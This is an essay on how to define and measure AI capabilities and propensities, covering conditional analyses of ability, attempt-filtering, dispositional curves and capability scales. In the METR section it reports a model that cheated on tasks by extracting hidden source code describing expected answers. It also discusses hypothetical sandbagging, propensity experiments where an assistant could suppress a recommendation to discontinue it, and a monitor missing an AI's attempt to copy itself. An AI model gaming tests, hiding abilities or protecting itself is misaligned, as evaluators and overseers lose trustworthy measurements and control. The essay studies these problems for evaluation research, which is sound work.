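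The third demand is that accidental success should not count. Suppose the forgeries in Kevin's test all happen to be in worse condition than the genuine vases, and he sorts them only by condition. He reliably gets every vase right, but he isn't detecting forgeries. Harding and Sharadin's equivalent for a language model is the prompt "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" A model that prints 57 has given the correct sum only because the user asked for that number. In a variant, the user asks for a random number between 50 and 60 and the model happens to print 57. Neither answer is evidence that the model can add.

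According to Harding and Sharadin, most people who work on machine learning assume a simpler account, on which a model can do something if it does so reliably under some set of background conditions. This account correctly excludes lucky guesses and allows for failures in bad light, but it wrongly implies that Kevin can sort vases by their condition.

Shortcuts like Kevin's have a long history in machine learning. In 2019 McCoy and colleagues studied BERT, an early language model that scored well at judging whether one sentence follows from another. They found that three simple rules could explain most of its success. One rule was to answer "yes" whenever the two sentences shared enough words, which would lead a model to infer "the judge thanked the lawyer" from "the lawyer thanked the judge". When they wrote examples on which the rules gave the wrong answer, BERT did much worse. Memorisation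 can also inflate a model's score. Researchers testing whether GPT-4 could tell causes from effects found that it had largely memorised one of the standard question sets.

The problem persists in stronger models. *DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark published in November, tests whether AI agents can locate the root cause of a fault and support their answer with evidence. Depending on the model, 15% to 23% of correct answers lacked that support, and the share did not clearly rise or fall with model strength. Some of those answers may have been guesses and others shortcuts, but a correct answer reached in either way does not show that the agent traced the fault.

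A shortcut can sometimes be good enough. Harding and Sharadin say that if Kevin's rule gave the right answer for all vases, we could fairly say he can detect forgeries by using a rule. Success is a coincidence only if the shortcut and the real skill would give different answers in some possible case.

### Adding a condition

Before testing a model on a task, an evaluator has to decide what counts as doing the task. For adding two-digit numbers, she needs a set of queries, such as the pair 23 and 34, and a success condition, such as that the output equals their sum. A prompt then turns each query into an input. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that the evaluator also needs a theory of capability, because treating a test score as evidence that a model is capable already assumes something about what being capable is.

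Harding and Sharadin's theory adapts the conditional analysis of human ability, with a condition on the model's output in place of trying. In slightly simplified notation, it reads:

A model *M* can do *A* if and only if there is some set of background conditions *B* in which the following reliably holds across queries for *A*: if *M*'s output is best explained by its being directed at *A*, then *M* succeeds in doing *A*.

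To explain an output by what it is directed at is to explain it by a goal, as when we say that someone is running in order to catch a bus. Harding and Sharadin judge such explanations by how well they predict what would happen in other circumstances. They propose a behavioural test, on which an output is directed at *A* if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The model's output changes when the tester makes changes to the input that are relevant to *A*.
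2. The model's output stays the same when the tester makes changes that are irrelevant to *A*.

Suppose a model answers 57 when a user asks for 23 + 34. Replacing 23 with 24 is a relevant change, so if the model is adding, its answer should change. Asking for "the sum of 23 and 34" is an irrelevant change and should leave the answer the same. A model that prints 57 because the user asked for 57 fails the first condition, because it will also print 57 for 24 + 34. A model that prints a random number between 50 and 60 will usually fail the second, and so will UNIFORM. The first condition requires only a different answer, not a correct one, so a model can pass the test and still be wrong, which makes it possible for a model to try and fail.

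To apply the first condition, a tester has to choose relevant changes to the input that alter the correct answer. Changing 23 + 34 to 24 + 33 changes both numbers, but a model that is adding should still output 57. Similarly, a model that classifies film reviews should label two quite different favourable reviews "positive".

The new clause may not be necessary for excluding coincidences, because a sufficiently varied set of queries would expose most of them anyway. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) omits the clause and defines a capability as average performance that stays well above a baseline across a range of queries and prompts and survives small changes in their meaning. A model that always prints 57 lacks the capability to add under that definition too. The two definitions differ when a model refuses half the queries or does something else with them, because an average counts all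 of those outputs as failures, whereas Harding and Sharadin set them aside. The main practical effect of their clause is therefore to keep such outputs from counting against the model.

### Counting only the attempts

Harding and Sharadin turn the definition into a protocol with five steps:

1. Decide what counts as doing *A*, and generate many queries.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, and carry out the next two steps for each set.
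3. Put every query to the model and record its output.
4. Using a test registered in advance, throw away the outputs that are not directed at *A*.
5. Conclude that the model can do *A* if, under at least one set of conditions, it reliably succeeds on the queries that remain. Otherwise, conclude that it cannot.

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 100 sums. In 60 cases the output passes the test for being directed at adding, and 57 of those answers are correct. In the other 40 cases the model refuses, changes the subject or repeats a number from the prompt, and none of those outputs is correct. The model's raw score is 57%, but its score on the conditional analysis is 57 out of 60, or 95%.

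The protocol also settles an ambiguity in the definition. In elementary logic, "if *P*, then *Q*" is true whenever *P* is false. On that reading, the conditional would hold for the 40 non-attempts as well as the 57 successes, and the model would score 97%. Harding and Sharadin discard the non-attempts, which makes clear that they want the success rate among attempts.

That rate can mislead when there are few attempts. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a second model tries only two of the 100 sums and gets both right. It scores 100% and appears better at adding than the first model. But a model that succeeds on only half its attempts would get two out of two a quarter of the time, while it would get 57 or more out of 60 less than once in a trillion runs.

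Harding and Sharadin answer that a judgement of reliability must take account of how many outputs the evaluator threw away, and that we should be wary of crediting a model with an ability when it tries on only a narrow range of queries. In such cases, they suggest looking for evidence in the model's internal states. The range of queries matters as much as the number of attempts. If the first model's 60 attempts were all on sums as easy as 10 + 10, its 95% success rate would be a good estimate of its ability to do easy sums but a poor estimate of its ability to add. An evaluator should therefore report the success rate, the number of attempts and which queries the model attempted.

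On this analysis, a prompt or a round of training can change a model's score by changing either how often the model attempts the task or how often its attempts succeed. Showing a model a few worked examples may make it attempt the intended task more often, because the examples indicate what the task is. Asking it to write out intermediate steps makes its attempts more successful. The analysis also gives a plausible account of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers adjust a model towards the kinds of answer that people prefer. This training makes a model produce hate speech much less often, but it changes the model relatively little, a small amount of further training can undo it, and some prompts get around it. Harding and Sharadin conclude that the training usually reduces how often a model tries without changing its success rate when it does.

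The clause about direction also limits how an evaluator may search for the best conditions. Harding and Sharadin think that a fair comparison should give each model the prompt that suits it, since different models respond best to different prompts. Without some restriction, an evaluator could then put the answer in the prompt. They rule this out because the model would only be repeating what it had read. To detect copying, the evaluator has to change the question while leaving the planted answer as it was. If her software updates both together, a model that only copies will pass the test for adding.

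So far, later work has adopted the proposal's vocabulary more than its central clause. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) follows Harding and Sharadin in asking evaluators to specify which system they are testing and under what background conditions. But its list of elements for describing an evaluation omits whether the model attempted the task.

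### When a model cheats

In June 2026, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, was measuring the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR detected cheating more often than for any other public model it had tested with the same basic software, and it had to decide what to do with the many runs affected. It defined cheating as improving the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

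The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

If the capability is solving software tasks within their rules, the conditional analysis supports discarding the cheating runs. The best explanation of a run that extracts the hidden answer is that it was aimed at getting a pass, so it is not an attempt at the task, just as printing 57 on request is not an attempt at addition. Counting the run as a success would credit the model for a coincidence, while counting it as a failure would confuse how well the model does the task with how often it attempts it, much like marking a refusal as a wrong sum.

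But the analysis also gives us reason to doubt the resulting figure of 71 hours. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, so the model is in much the same position as the one that tried only two sums. If GPT-5.6 Sol tended to cheat on tasks it could not otherwise have solved, the remaining runs also overrepresent the tasks it was good at, and 71 hours is too high. The right estimate depends on how the discarded runs would have gone if the model had not cheated. It is 11.3 hours if all of them would have failed, and over 270 hours if all of them would have succeeded.

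METR calls none of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. It relied instead on other test results, which OpenAI had shared with it, and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art on software and research tasks. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says that the review did not change its conclusions.)

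METR's standard method, which counts cheating runs as failures, is still useful to someone who wants to give the model tasks as it is and needs honest solutions. She should care how often the model will produce one, even if it could have done so more often. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the model was roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on this measure. But the measure mixes capability with propensity, so the 11.3-hour figure doesn't show that longer tasks are beyond the model.

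The conditional analysis requires only that the model succeed under some set of background conditions, and METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of instructions can affect how often models cheat. An evaluator could therefore look for wording under which the model attempts the long tasks honestly, and retest it on those tasks. On this analysis, retesting seems a better remedy than any rule for scoring the existing runs.

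She would also need a good way of telling which runs involved cheating. The simplest behavioural test would not catch a model that extracts the expected answer. The hidden answer would change if she changed the task and stay the same if she only reworded it, and the model's output would match it in both cases. She could expose the cheating by planting a wrong answer in the hidden code and checking whether the model repeated it.

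### Whether the model is really trying

Harding and Sharadin call an output that passes their test an attempt, and say that the model "tries", but they insist that their account does not depend on whether this really counts as trying. Kittle argues that the idea of trying made the older conditional analysis circular. Their behavioural test avoids this problem, because a tester can check whether an answer changes with the numbers without first asking what the model is able to do.

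This notion of trying requires very little. A pocket calculator counts as trying to add every time someone enters a sum, though nobody thinks that it makes an effort or has a will. This is an advantage for an account meant to cover things that may not be agents.

The notion becomes more problematic when the capability itself involves an aim. Adding can be done mechanically, but deceiving someone normally means acting in order to give them a false belief. A model that repeats a popular misconception says something false but does not deceive anyone in that sense. To show that a false statement was aimed at deception, a tester would have to vary factors relevant to deception, such as what the user already believes or how much misleading the user would advance the model's assigned goal, and check that the output changes accordingly.

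Studies do not always meet this standard. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research into whether AI systems scheme against their users, argues that many such studies describe models in terms of beliefs and goals without findings that justify doing so. In one study it discusses, a model did not mention a request it had received, and the researchers concluded that models can deceive spontaneously. The omission may have been deceptive, but the model may instead have treated the request as unimportant. Researchers who use the conditional analysis still have to choose between these explanations.

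Perhaps "directed at" is only a useful way of speaking. Harding and Sharadin say it is tempting to see their condition as a step towards instrumentalism about trying, a view they associate with the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Roughly, an instrumentalist thinks we may say that a thing is trying to do something whenever saying so helps us predict what it does. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) takes a similar approach to agency. It counts an AI system as an agent to the extent that the system adapts its actions as if it had beliefs and goals, and leaves open whether it really has them.

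*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) also relies on the best explanation of a system's behaviour. It argues that we may ascribe free will to an AI system if that explanation treats it as an intentional agent with alternatives to choose from and causal control over its actions. Causal control requires that something analogous to a mental state makes the difference to what the system does. A model might pass the behavioural test for adding without meeting this requirement, so a capability in Harding and Sharadin's sense does not imply free will.

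Even if it is only a way of speaking to say that a model tries to do something, it doesn't follow that the same is true of its capabilities. Whether a model's answer would change if a 23 in the question were replaced with 24 is a fact about the model, whether or not anyone finds it helpful to describe the model as having goals.

A more serious problem is that several goals may fit the same facts. Imagine a model that adds each column of digits but never carries, so that it gives 51 for 27 + 34. It passes the test for adding, since its answer changes to 52 when 27 becomes 28 and stays the same when the tester rewords the question. We would naturally say that it is trying to add and getting it wrong. But Harding and Sharadin also say that the better explanation is the one that predicts better, and "adding without carrying" predicts this model's answers perfectly. By that standard, the model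 was never trying to add the numbers whose sum requires carrying. If the evaluator discards those answers, the model gets all the remaining sums right, and any systematic error could be hidden in the same way.

The best solution is probably to require that an explanation do more than predict accurately. The evaluator could look at how the model came to behave as it does. If its developers trained it by rewarding correct sums, its failure to carry is a defect in its adding, not a different activity that it performs well. Harding and Sharadin mention the view that a thing's goals depend on its history, but they do not commit to it. Alternatively, the evaluator could fix a short list of rival explanations in advance, such as guessing, copying and refusing, and treat everything else as an attempt. This would stop her from explaining failures away after seeing them, though someone would still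 have to justify the list.

### Models that never try

Harding and Sharadin recognise that Lehrer's objection, the case of the man who cannot bring himself to take a red sweet, applies to their account too. Suppose that safety training worked perfectly, so that a model never tried to produce hate speech, whatever the prompt. We would naturally say that the training had removed the ability. Yet the model might still be such that if it tried to produce hate speech, it would succeed.

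Harding and Sharadin are not sure that this conditional is definitely true or false, because their notion of trying is so thin. In case it is true, they offer an amendment taken from Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan. It requires that some action be practically available to the model such that, if the model tried to perform that action, it would typically do *A*. They avoid Kittle's objection about flowers, which don't decide anything, by explaining availability in terms of probabilities. On their account, an action is available to a language model to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that counts as performing it.

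This gives the expected verdict about the perfectly trained model, but because almost any text has some chance of appearing, evaluators need a threshold below which an action no longer counts as available. Even a very low probability can matter when a model is widely used. If a model produces instructions for a weapon once in a million conversations, we should expect it to do so about a thousand times in a billion conversations.

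The amendment also makes what a model can do depend partly on what it is likely to do, which undermines the separation of competence from performance. In *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) instead treat what a system is "disposed to attempt" as a matter of its propensities. For most purposes this seems better. If an evaluator reports that a model has lost an ability because it never tries to use it, a reader may conclude that the danger has gone, even though an hour of further training might bring it back. *The Master Key Hypothesis* calls a capability latent if prompting or otherwise steering the model would bring it out, and absent if the model would need training to acquire it. If very little training is enough to elicit an ability, Harding and Sharadin themselves regard this as indirect evidence that the model already had it.

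UNIFORM raises a related difficulty. Its outputs do not depend on its inputs, so it never tries to do anything, except in the rare runs where chance makes it look as if it does. If a conditional counts as reliable whenever nothing has falsified it, then UNIFORM can do everything, which is the result Harding and Sharadin wanted to avoid. Their warning about models that try on only a narrow range of queries would stop a sensible evaluator from drawing this conclusion, but the warning is about evidence, and the problem is that the definition does not specify how often a model must try. The obvious repair is to require a reasonable number of attempts under the conditions in question. But the perfectly trained model would then lack the ability to produce hate speech, for much the same reason as UNIFORM. Distinguishing the two would require something other than their attempts, such as a mechanism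 that remains inside the trained model and that UNIFORM never had.

### What behaviour leaves open

Some capabilities would make no difference to behaviour under any conditions. Harding and Sharadin's example is a capability for genuine understanding of language, as opposed to mere sensitivity to which words tend to occur together. If the two always produce the same outputs, we cannot use behavioural tests to determine which one a model has.

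In other cases, the tester cannot find the changes that the test requires. Nearly any change to a passage alters what counts as a correct translation of it, so there may be no irrelevant changes to use in testing whether a model is translating. Memorisation creates a similar problem. A tester can reword a question that a model may have seen during training, but it is unclear how much she must reword it before a correct answer stops being evidence of memory. This is especially hard to judge for commercial models, because their developers keep the training data private.

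A model's outputs might also conceal what it can do. For example, a model might always give the correct sum plus one. Its answers change with the numbers and stay the same when the tester rewords the question, so it passes the test for adding. But every answer is wrong, so the protocol concludes that it cannot add. Yet the model could hardly miss by exactly one every time unless it had some way of working out the correct sum. The pattern might come from a simple fault in the last step, or the output might be directed at hiding an ability. An evaluator could look for a prompt that stops the errors, such as one saying that nothing depends on the model's score. If she found one, the definition would rightly credit the model with the ability, since it requires success under only some conditions. If she did not, the model's behaviour would give her no grounds for choosing between the two explanations.

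Harding and Sharadin accept these limits. They offer the behavioural test as only one way to apply their definition, and they say that researchers may need to look inside the model to find the best explanation of an output, and to intervene on its representations, the internal states that carry information about the input. In the plus-one case, a researcher might find that the model computes the correct sum and then alters it, and might get the correct answer by blocking the alteration. That would be good evidence that the model can add, even though it had never given a correct answer before.

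## Measuring capabilities and propensities as dispositions

Researchers often cannot look inside a model, but Voudouris and colleagues argue that they can still measure what it is disposed to do. A glassmaker can measure how fragile a wine glass is by striking it harder and harder until it breaks, even without knowing anything about the molecular structure of glass. Evaluators could test AI systems similarly if they knew what makes a task harder or a temptation stronger.

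### From a score to a curve

On this proposal, capabilities and propensities are both dispositions, and to measure either is to estimate the function

*p*(*v* | *π*, *θ*).

Here *v* is a behaviour, such as giving the correct answer to a sum. *π* stands for the features of the context that affect whether the behaviour occurs, such as the length of the numbers. *θ* stands for the features of the system that affect it, which may include more than a model's weights. The bar means "given", so the expression is the probability of the behaviour given the context and the system. An evaluator keeps the system the same, changes the context, and records how often the behaviour occurs.

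Voudouris and colleagues take three commitments from a 1982 paper on dispositions by Prior, Pargetter and Jackson. First, a disposition has a causal basis, meaning that properties of the system and of the context together cause the behaviour. Second, dispositions come in degrees. Third, systems can be compared even if nobody has tested them in identical contexts. The causal basis matters most in practice. If a model does badly on one examiner's questions only because they are long, then *π* should include question length rather than the examiner's name, and we should expect the model to do just as badly on anyone else's long questions.

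As an invented example, suppose that a system's chance of correctly adding two numbers of *d* digits is

1 / (1 + exp(*d* − 6)).

The system gets 88% of four-digit sums right, 50% of six-digit sums and 12% of eight-digit sums. The formula also predicts 73% for five-digit sums, which an evaluator could check.

The number of digits is a demand, a feature that makes the task harder. Voudouris and colleagues define a capability as a disposition that shows itself more or less often as demands vary, and a propensity as one that does so as incentives vary. They use "incentive" broadly, to include a moral justification for the request, a user who seems vulnerable, or signs that someone is monitoring the conversation. The same mathematics applies to both, and only the features that the evaluator varies are different.

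### What an average leaves out

Suppose that two systems take a test in which half the questions are easy and half are hard. System A gets 90% of the easy questions right and 35% of the hard ones, while System B gets 62.5% of each. Both average 62.5%, but their averages come apart if the test has a different mix of questions:

| Share of easy questions | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 79% | 62.5% |
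| 50% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 20% | 46% | 62.5% |

Neither system changes from row to row, yet the ranking reverses. The equal scores also hide that what the designers regarded as difficulty does not affect System B's performance. Its failures must depend on chance or on something the designers did not vary.

Voudouris and colleagues compare averaging benchmark results to measuring the temperature of tea without a thermometer. Someone dips in eight makeshift indicators, including a piece of chocolate and a hand, finds that five react, and reports a temperature of 62.5%. The figure would tend to rise with the heat of the tea, but it would also depend on which indicators were used. They also cite a systematic review of 445 language-model benchmarks, which found that nearly half tried to measure something whose definition was contested or missing, over a quarter used questions that were convenient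 to collect, and fewer than one in six used any statistical test to support comparisons.

An average score is a good guide when the test questions resemble the work the system will do. For example, a company can estimate how many of last year's customer enquiries a model could have answered by testing it on a random sample of them. The average becomes misleading when someone treats it as a property of the model and expects it to hold for other kinds of questions.

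### Difficulty inferred from failure

Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, estimates how difficult each question is as well as how able each test-taker is. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance that system *j* answers question *i* correctly is

exp(*θ*ⱼ − *b*ᵢ) / (1 + exp(*θ*ⱼ − *b*ᵢ)),

where *θ*ⱼ is now a single number for the system's ability and *b*ᵢ is the question's difficulty. The chance is 50% when the two are equal. The invented formula for adding has exactly this form, with an ability of 6 and a difficulty equal to the number of digits.

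An evaluator can measure difficulty by counting digits before anyone takes the test. In most applications to AI, however, researchers estimate abilities and difficulties together from a table of which systems got which questions right. Voudouris and colleagues object that this is circular, since a question counts as difficult because systems failed it. The resulting difficulty score does not show what made the question difficult. Two questions with the same score may require quite different skills, and nobody could use the score to write a third, equally hard question.

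They also object that the estimates depend on which other systems took the test, although a system's capability does not. This seems too strong. If the Rasch model fits the data well, adding more systems may move the zero point of the scale, but it should leave the gaps between abilities roughly the same. The objection holds when the model fits badly. For example, if older systems struggle with arithmetic and newer ones with jokes, whether arithmetic questions are rated harder than jokes will depend on how many systems of each kind took the test.

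Neither objection applies to item response theory when researchers combine it with a theory of the task. Memory researchers, for example, can predict that a list will be harder to recall if the distracting items between its entries are the same items in a different order. The linear logistic test model, a variant of item response theory, calculates a question's difficulty from its features, perhaps by adding one amount for each digit and another for each carry. Researchers can therefore use it to make predictions about questions that no system has attempted.

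### Setting the demands in advance

Voudouris and colleagues sketch how an evaluator might measure arithmetic ability, though they report no data. The evaluator first decides exactly which system she is testing, since a glass can behave differently when it is in a protective box. She then proposes what might make a problem difficult, such as the number of steps, the length of the numbers and the amount of carrying, and measures these features in each problem before the system sees it. She varies them systematically and estimates the chance of a correct answer for each combination. She might summarise the results as the largest number of steps at which the system still usually succeeds.

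In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) set demands in advance on a much larger scale. They wrote rubrics for 18 kinds of demand, including logical reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences, with levels from 0 to 5 or above. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and on a sample of questions its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people. Zhou and colleagues ran 15 language models on the questions and defined a model's ability for each kind of demand as the level at which it has a 50% chance of success. METR's time horizon is the same kind of measure, with task length as the demand.

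In one example from the 2025 preprint of their paper, a Llama model has an ability of 4.3 on the natural-science scale and answers 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Adding 500 copies of every level-5 question would lower its average below 40%, but its success rate at each level, and therefore its ability, would stay the same. Differences in demands can also explain seemingly contradictory results. One DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on one benchmark of mathematical reasoning and 13.3% on another, whose questions were far more demanding. None of the 20 benchmarks was both sensitive to what its designers claimed to measure and free of other substantial demands. MedCalcBench, for instance, was supposed to test medical calculation but mainly tested whether a model could process the information it was given.

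The ratings also help to forecast which questions a model will get right. Zhou and colleagues scored their forecasts by how often a randomly chosen question that the model got right had been given a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen question it got wrong, so guessing would score 0.5. Forecasts from the demand ratings scored about 0.84 on familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. A language model they trained to make the same forecasts did equally well on familiar tasks but worse on new ones. Microsoft's summary of the research, *ADeLe*, instead reports that the forecasts were about 88% accurate for models such as GPT-4o. That figure is harder to interpret, because always predicting success for a model that succeeds 80% of the time would be 80% accurate.

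Accurate forecasts on new benchmarks are good evidence that the ratings as a whole capture something important, but it is less clear that each scale isolates a cause of failure. When Zhou and colleagues plot success at level 2 of a scale, they use only questions on which no other demand exceeds 2, but at level 4 they allow the other demands to reach 4. The other demands can therefore rise along with the one being studied, and may account for part of the decline in success. To show that a particular demand causes failure, researchers would need to vary it while holding the others constant.

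Knowing the causes of a system's performance matters especially when a task is too dangerous to test. Voudouris and colleagues suggest testing harmless tasks that share the relevant demands and extrapolating from the results, as engineers estimate a structure's breaking load without breaking it. Engineers can do this because they have broken other samples of the material and know how it behaves near the breaking point. An evaluator who tested the invented adder only on sums of up to four digits would see success rates of 88% or more. To predict the 12% rate at eight digits, she would have to know that the same curve holds for longer sums. Voudouris and colleagues acknowledge that AI research has no mature theory to support such extrapolation.

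### Measuring propensities

Testers often study propensities by trying to provoke a system into misbehaving. This can show that misbehaviour is possible, but a few hostile prompts provide little evidence about how the system behaves elsewhere. Voudouris and colleagues again offer an example without data, about honesty under pressure. The evaluator varies how well the user justifies a request, how urgent it seems and whether anyone appears to be monitoring. However, they propose to count how often the system gives disallowed advice, which need not be dishonest, since forbidden instructions can be accurate. Their test would measure willingness to break a rule instead of honesty, so choosing *π* carefully does not help if *v* is the wrong behaviour.

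In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with 11 scenarios in which a model could do something people would disapprove of. In one, an assistant that sorts a chief executive's messages could suppress a recommendation to discontinue the assistant. They independently varied 12 features of the scenarios and collected over 600,000 samples from 23 models. Six features were "strategic", such as whether the AI was under threat or whether a person would review its actions. The other six included the date and instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour. In a preregistered study, the two groups of features predicted misbehaviour about equally well. They found no trend towards strategic features mattering more, or less, in more capable models. More capable models did tend to be more sensitive to conflicts between their goals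 and people's, but individual models varied a lot.

Järviniemi and colleagues' first scenarios produced almost no misbehaviour, so they adjusted them, which risked misleading comparisons. Suppose a tester adjusts a scenario involving a threat until a model misbehaves, then finds less misbehaviour when she removes the threat. This drop may not show that the model was protecting itself, because she kept that version of the scenario for its unusually high count of misbehaviour, and almost any change would probably have lowered it. The researchers reduced this risk by testing their adjustments on random combinations of features and on randomly chosen models.

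Both extremes of a propensity can be harmful. An investor can take too many risks or too few. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, therefore give each question an ideal band. Leaving out a scaling factor, a system with propensity *θ* succeeds with probability proportional to

*σ*(*a*(*θ* − *l*)) × *σ*(*a*(*u* − *θ*)),

where *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*x*)), *l* and *u* are the lower and upper limits of the band, and *a* sets how sharply success falls away outside it. For example, suppose a system likes red and has to choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, a slight preference for red is enough to make it fail. If the blue pot holds $200, it can like red much more and still choose correctly. When there is no upper limit, the second factor is 1 and the formula becomes an ordinary capability curve.

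Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested 12 models on questions easy enough that a lack of ability should rarely cause failure. They used prompts at seven levels of strength to push each model towards one extreme of a propensity or the other, and the estimated propensities usually followed the prompts closely. They also tested whether adding propensity ratings to the ratings of task demands improved forecasts of test results. On benchmarks the forecaster had not seen, the forecasting score rose by an average of only 0.019, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. It did not rise significantly on familiar benchmarks.

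*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* extends the method to 28 propensities, from risk aversion to hedonism, using 8,376 questions written by a language model. A second model judged which range of propensity levels would lead to the right answer to each question, without seeing the range the first model had intended. The two ranges matched exactly for 30.5% of questions, and their upper and lower limits each differed by at most one level for 83.2%. This comparison measures consistency between two models, without an independent standard of correctness, and there is not yet evidence that the battery's scales predict behaviour. José Hernández-Orallo co-wrote the battery, the two studies that rate questions in advance and the theoretical proposal, so their agreement about the method is not independent support for it.

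### Tendency or ability

A tendency can have a response curve without being an ability. For people with hay fever, the chance of sneezing rises with the amount of pollen in the air. This tendency has a causal basis, comes in degrees and varies from person to person, but it would be odd to call it an ability. Voudouris and colleagues could reply that pollen is not a demand, which seems right, but something counts as a demand only once someone has decided what counts as success. *Capabilities* makes this explicit by reserving the word "capability" for dispositions whose realisation interests us and calling the rest "mere dispositions".

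"Interest" is probably too broad, since people with hay fever take an interest in sneezing, which isn't an ability. It seems better to require a standard by which a system can do the thing well or badly. Adding has such a standard, and so does writing malware, whether or not anyone wants the malware. The curve for an ability is then a curve for meeting that standard, so a capability is a tendency to succeed.

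Like a raw score, the curve can understate an ability if the system often declines to act. An evaluator could instead estimate one function for attempting and another for succeeding given an attempt, using Harding and Sharadin's test of what counts as an attempt.

### Where "can" begins

The invented system's success rate falls gradually as the numbers get longer, but "can" usually calls for a yes or a no, so we need a threshold. At 50%, the system can add numbers of up to six digits, at 90% only three, and at 99% only one. Zhou and colleagues use 50% by convention, and they point out that an ability of 4 does not mean that a model solves most questions at level 4.

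The right threshold depends partly on how much harm a failure does. A bookkeeper would not say that software can add six-digit numbers if it gets half of the sums wrong, but a mathematician who solved half of the open problems she attempted would be exceptionally able. Errors in the accounts are costly and may go unnoticed, whereas someone can check a proof and discard it if it is wrong. The threshold also depends on how often guessing would succeed, since flipping a coin would, on average, reach a 50% threshold on a true-or-false test.

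The choice of threshold can change which system counts as better. Suppose a second system adds *d*-digit numbers correctly with probability 1/(1 + exp((*d* − 6)/3)). Both systems get half of their six-digit sums right, but the second gets only 73% of three-digit sums right, compared with the first's 95%, and 27% of nine-digit sums, compared with 5%. The first system is better at adding if we require 90% success, and the second is better if we require 20%. Such cases can't arise in the Rasch model, because every curve has the same slope. We can therefore compare whole curves, but it doesn't follow that we can rank any two systems by how capable they are.

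### When a demand is also an incentive

Voudouris and colleagues describe the two families of disposition as conceptually independent. The concepts do seem distinct, but one feature of a context can be both a demand and an incentive. A harder programming task, for example, demands more skill and gives a system more to gain by cheating. Some features, such as the date on which a scenario takes place, are not obviously either, and Voudouris and colleagues allow that there may be other kinds of feature.

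Experimental results can be ambiguous for the same reason. One small Llama model remained reluctant to answer beyond its knowledge even when Romero-Alvarado and colleagues prompted it to do so. They could not determine whether it was resisting the prompt or unable to follow it. In one of Järviniemi and colleagues' scenarios, a model reviews security alerts and may fail to report an AI's attempt to copy itself elsewhere. The report would be the same whether the model concealed the alert or overlooked it, and irrelevant material in the scenario could make the model more likely to overlook it.

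Evaluators can make progress by varying demands and incentives together. Suppose that a model fails to report 2% of ordinary alerts in short batches and 10% in long ones. If it fails to report alerts about AI systems at the same rates, carelessness is enough to explain the omissions. If the rates for those alerts are instead 12% in short batches and 20% in long ones, the subject of the alert seems to matter as well. But alerts about AI may be harder to understand, and evaluators can rule that out only if they matched the two kinds of alert for difficulty before the test.

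## Which system has the capability, and under what conditions

All of these measurements depend on the evaluator knowing which system she is testing and which conditions count. Both are easy to settle for a wine glass, which is a single object with a clear boundary, but an AI product has no such boundary. Voudouris and colleagues list four things people might mean by "the model": the bare mathematical function; that function with its prompts, sampling method and safety filters; the deployed system in an exchange with its users; and the full product with its search tools and fact-checkers. These have different dispositions, and Voudouris and colleagues think none of them is the right choice for every purpose.

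### Where the model stops

Harding and Sharadin identify the model with the bare function, whatever hardware it runs on, and argue that this fits practice. People rarely discuss what GPT-4 can do on a particular make of chip, and researchers vary the software around a model when they test it, sometimes even the tokenizer. Harding and Sharadin generalise from this that a feature of the surrounding software counts as part of the model to the extent that evaluators hold it fixed across all their evaluations.

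The rule and the choice can lead to different results. Researchers outside a company often reach its model through a website, where the developer's instructions and filters are always on. If everyone tests the model this way, the filters count as part of the model under the rule, although the bare function does not include them. Unlike the parts of a wine glass, the parts of a model would then depend on how laboratories test it. If the developer later gave one laboratory access without the filters, they would stop counting as part of the model, even though the product had not changed.

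The rule makes more sense as a convention about how to use the word "model", which is largely how Harding and Sharadin intend it. Which convention is good depends on what people need to know. A hospital that buys a chatbot needs to know what the chatbot does with its filters on. A regulator who fears that someone will steal the weights needs to know about the bare model, because a thief would not bother to run the filters. Voudouris and colleagues recommend that every evaluation focus on the system that users interact with, and add that safety evaluations may need to examine the base model more thoroughly. This seems right, provided each report says which system it evaluated.

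It is sometimes unclear whether the capability belongs to the AI system. In a human uplift study, people attempt something dangerous, such as breaking into a computer, with an AI system's help. Voudouris and colleagues point out that the result depends on the participants' skills, motivation and knowledge of how to bypass safeguards, perhaps more than on the AI system.

### Functions and running systems

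A mathematical function may also be the wrong kind of thing to have a disposition. Voudouris and colleagues require every disposition to have a causal basis, and they say that a model's parameters and architecture, together with a problem, cause its answer. But parameters are numbers, and numbers do not cause anything. Buijsman (2026) argues in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics* that a machine learning system, like other software, is an abstract object, a specification that many computers can carry out and that is not identical with any of them. He accepts that when a computer analyses a mammogram, physical events on its chip cause the result, but he holds that these causes belong to the particular computer and that, strictly speaking, there are none in the machine learning system.

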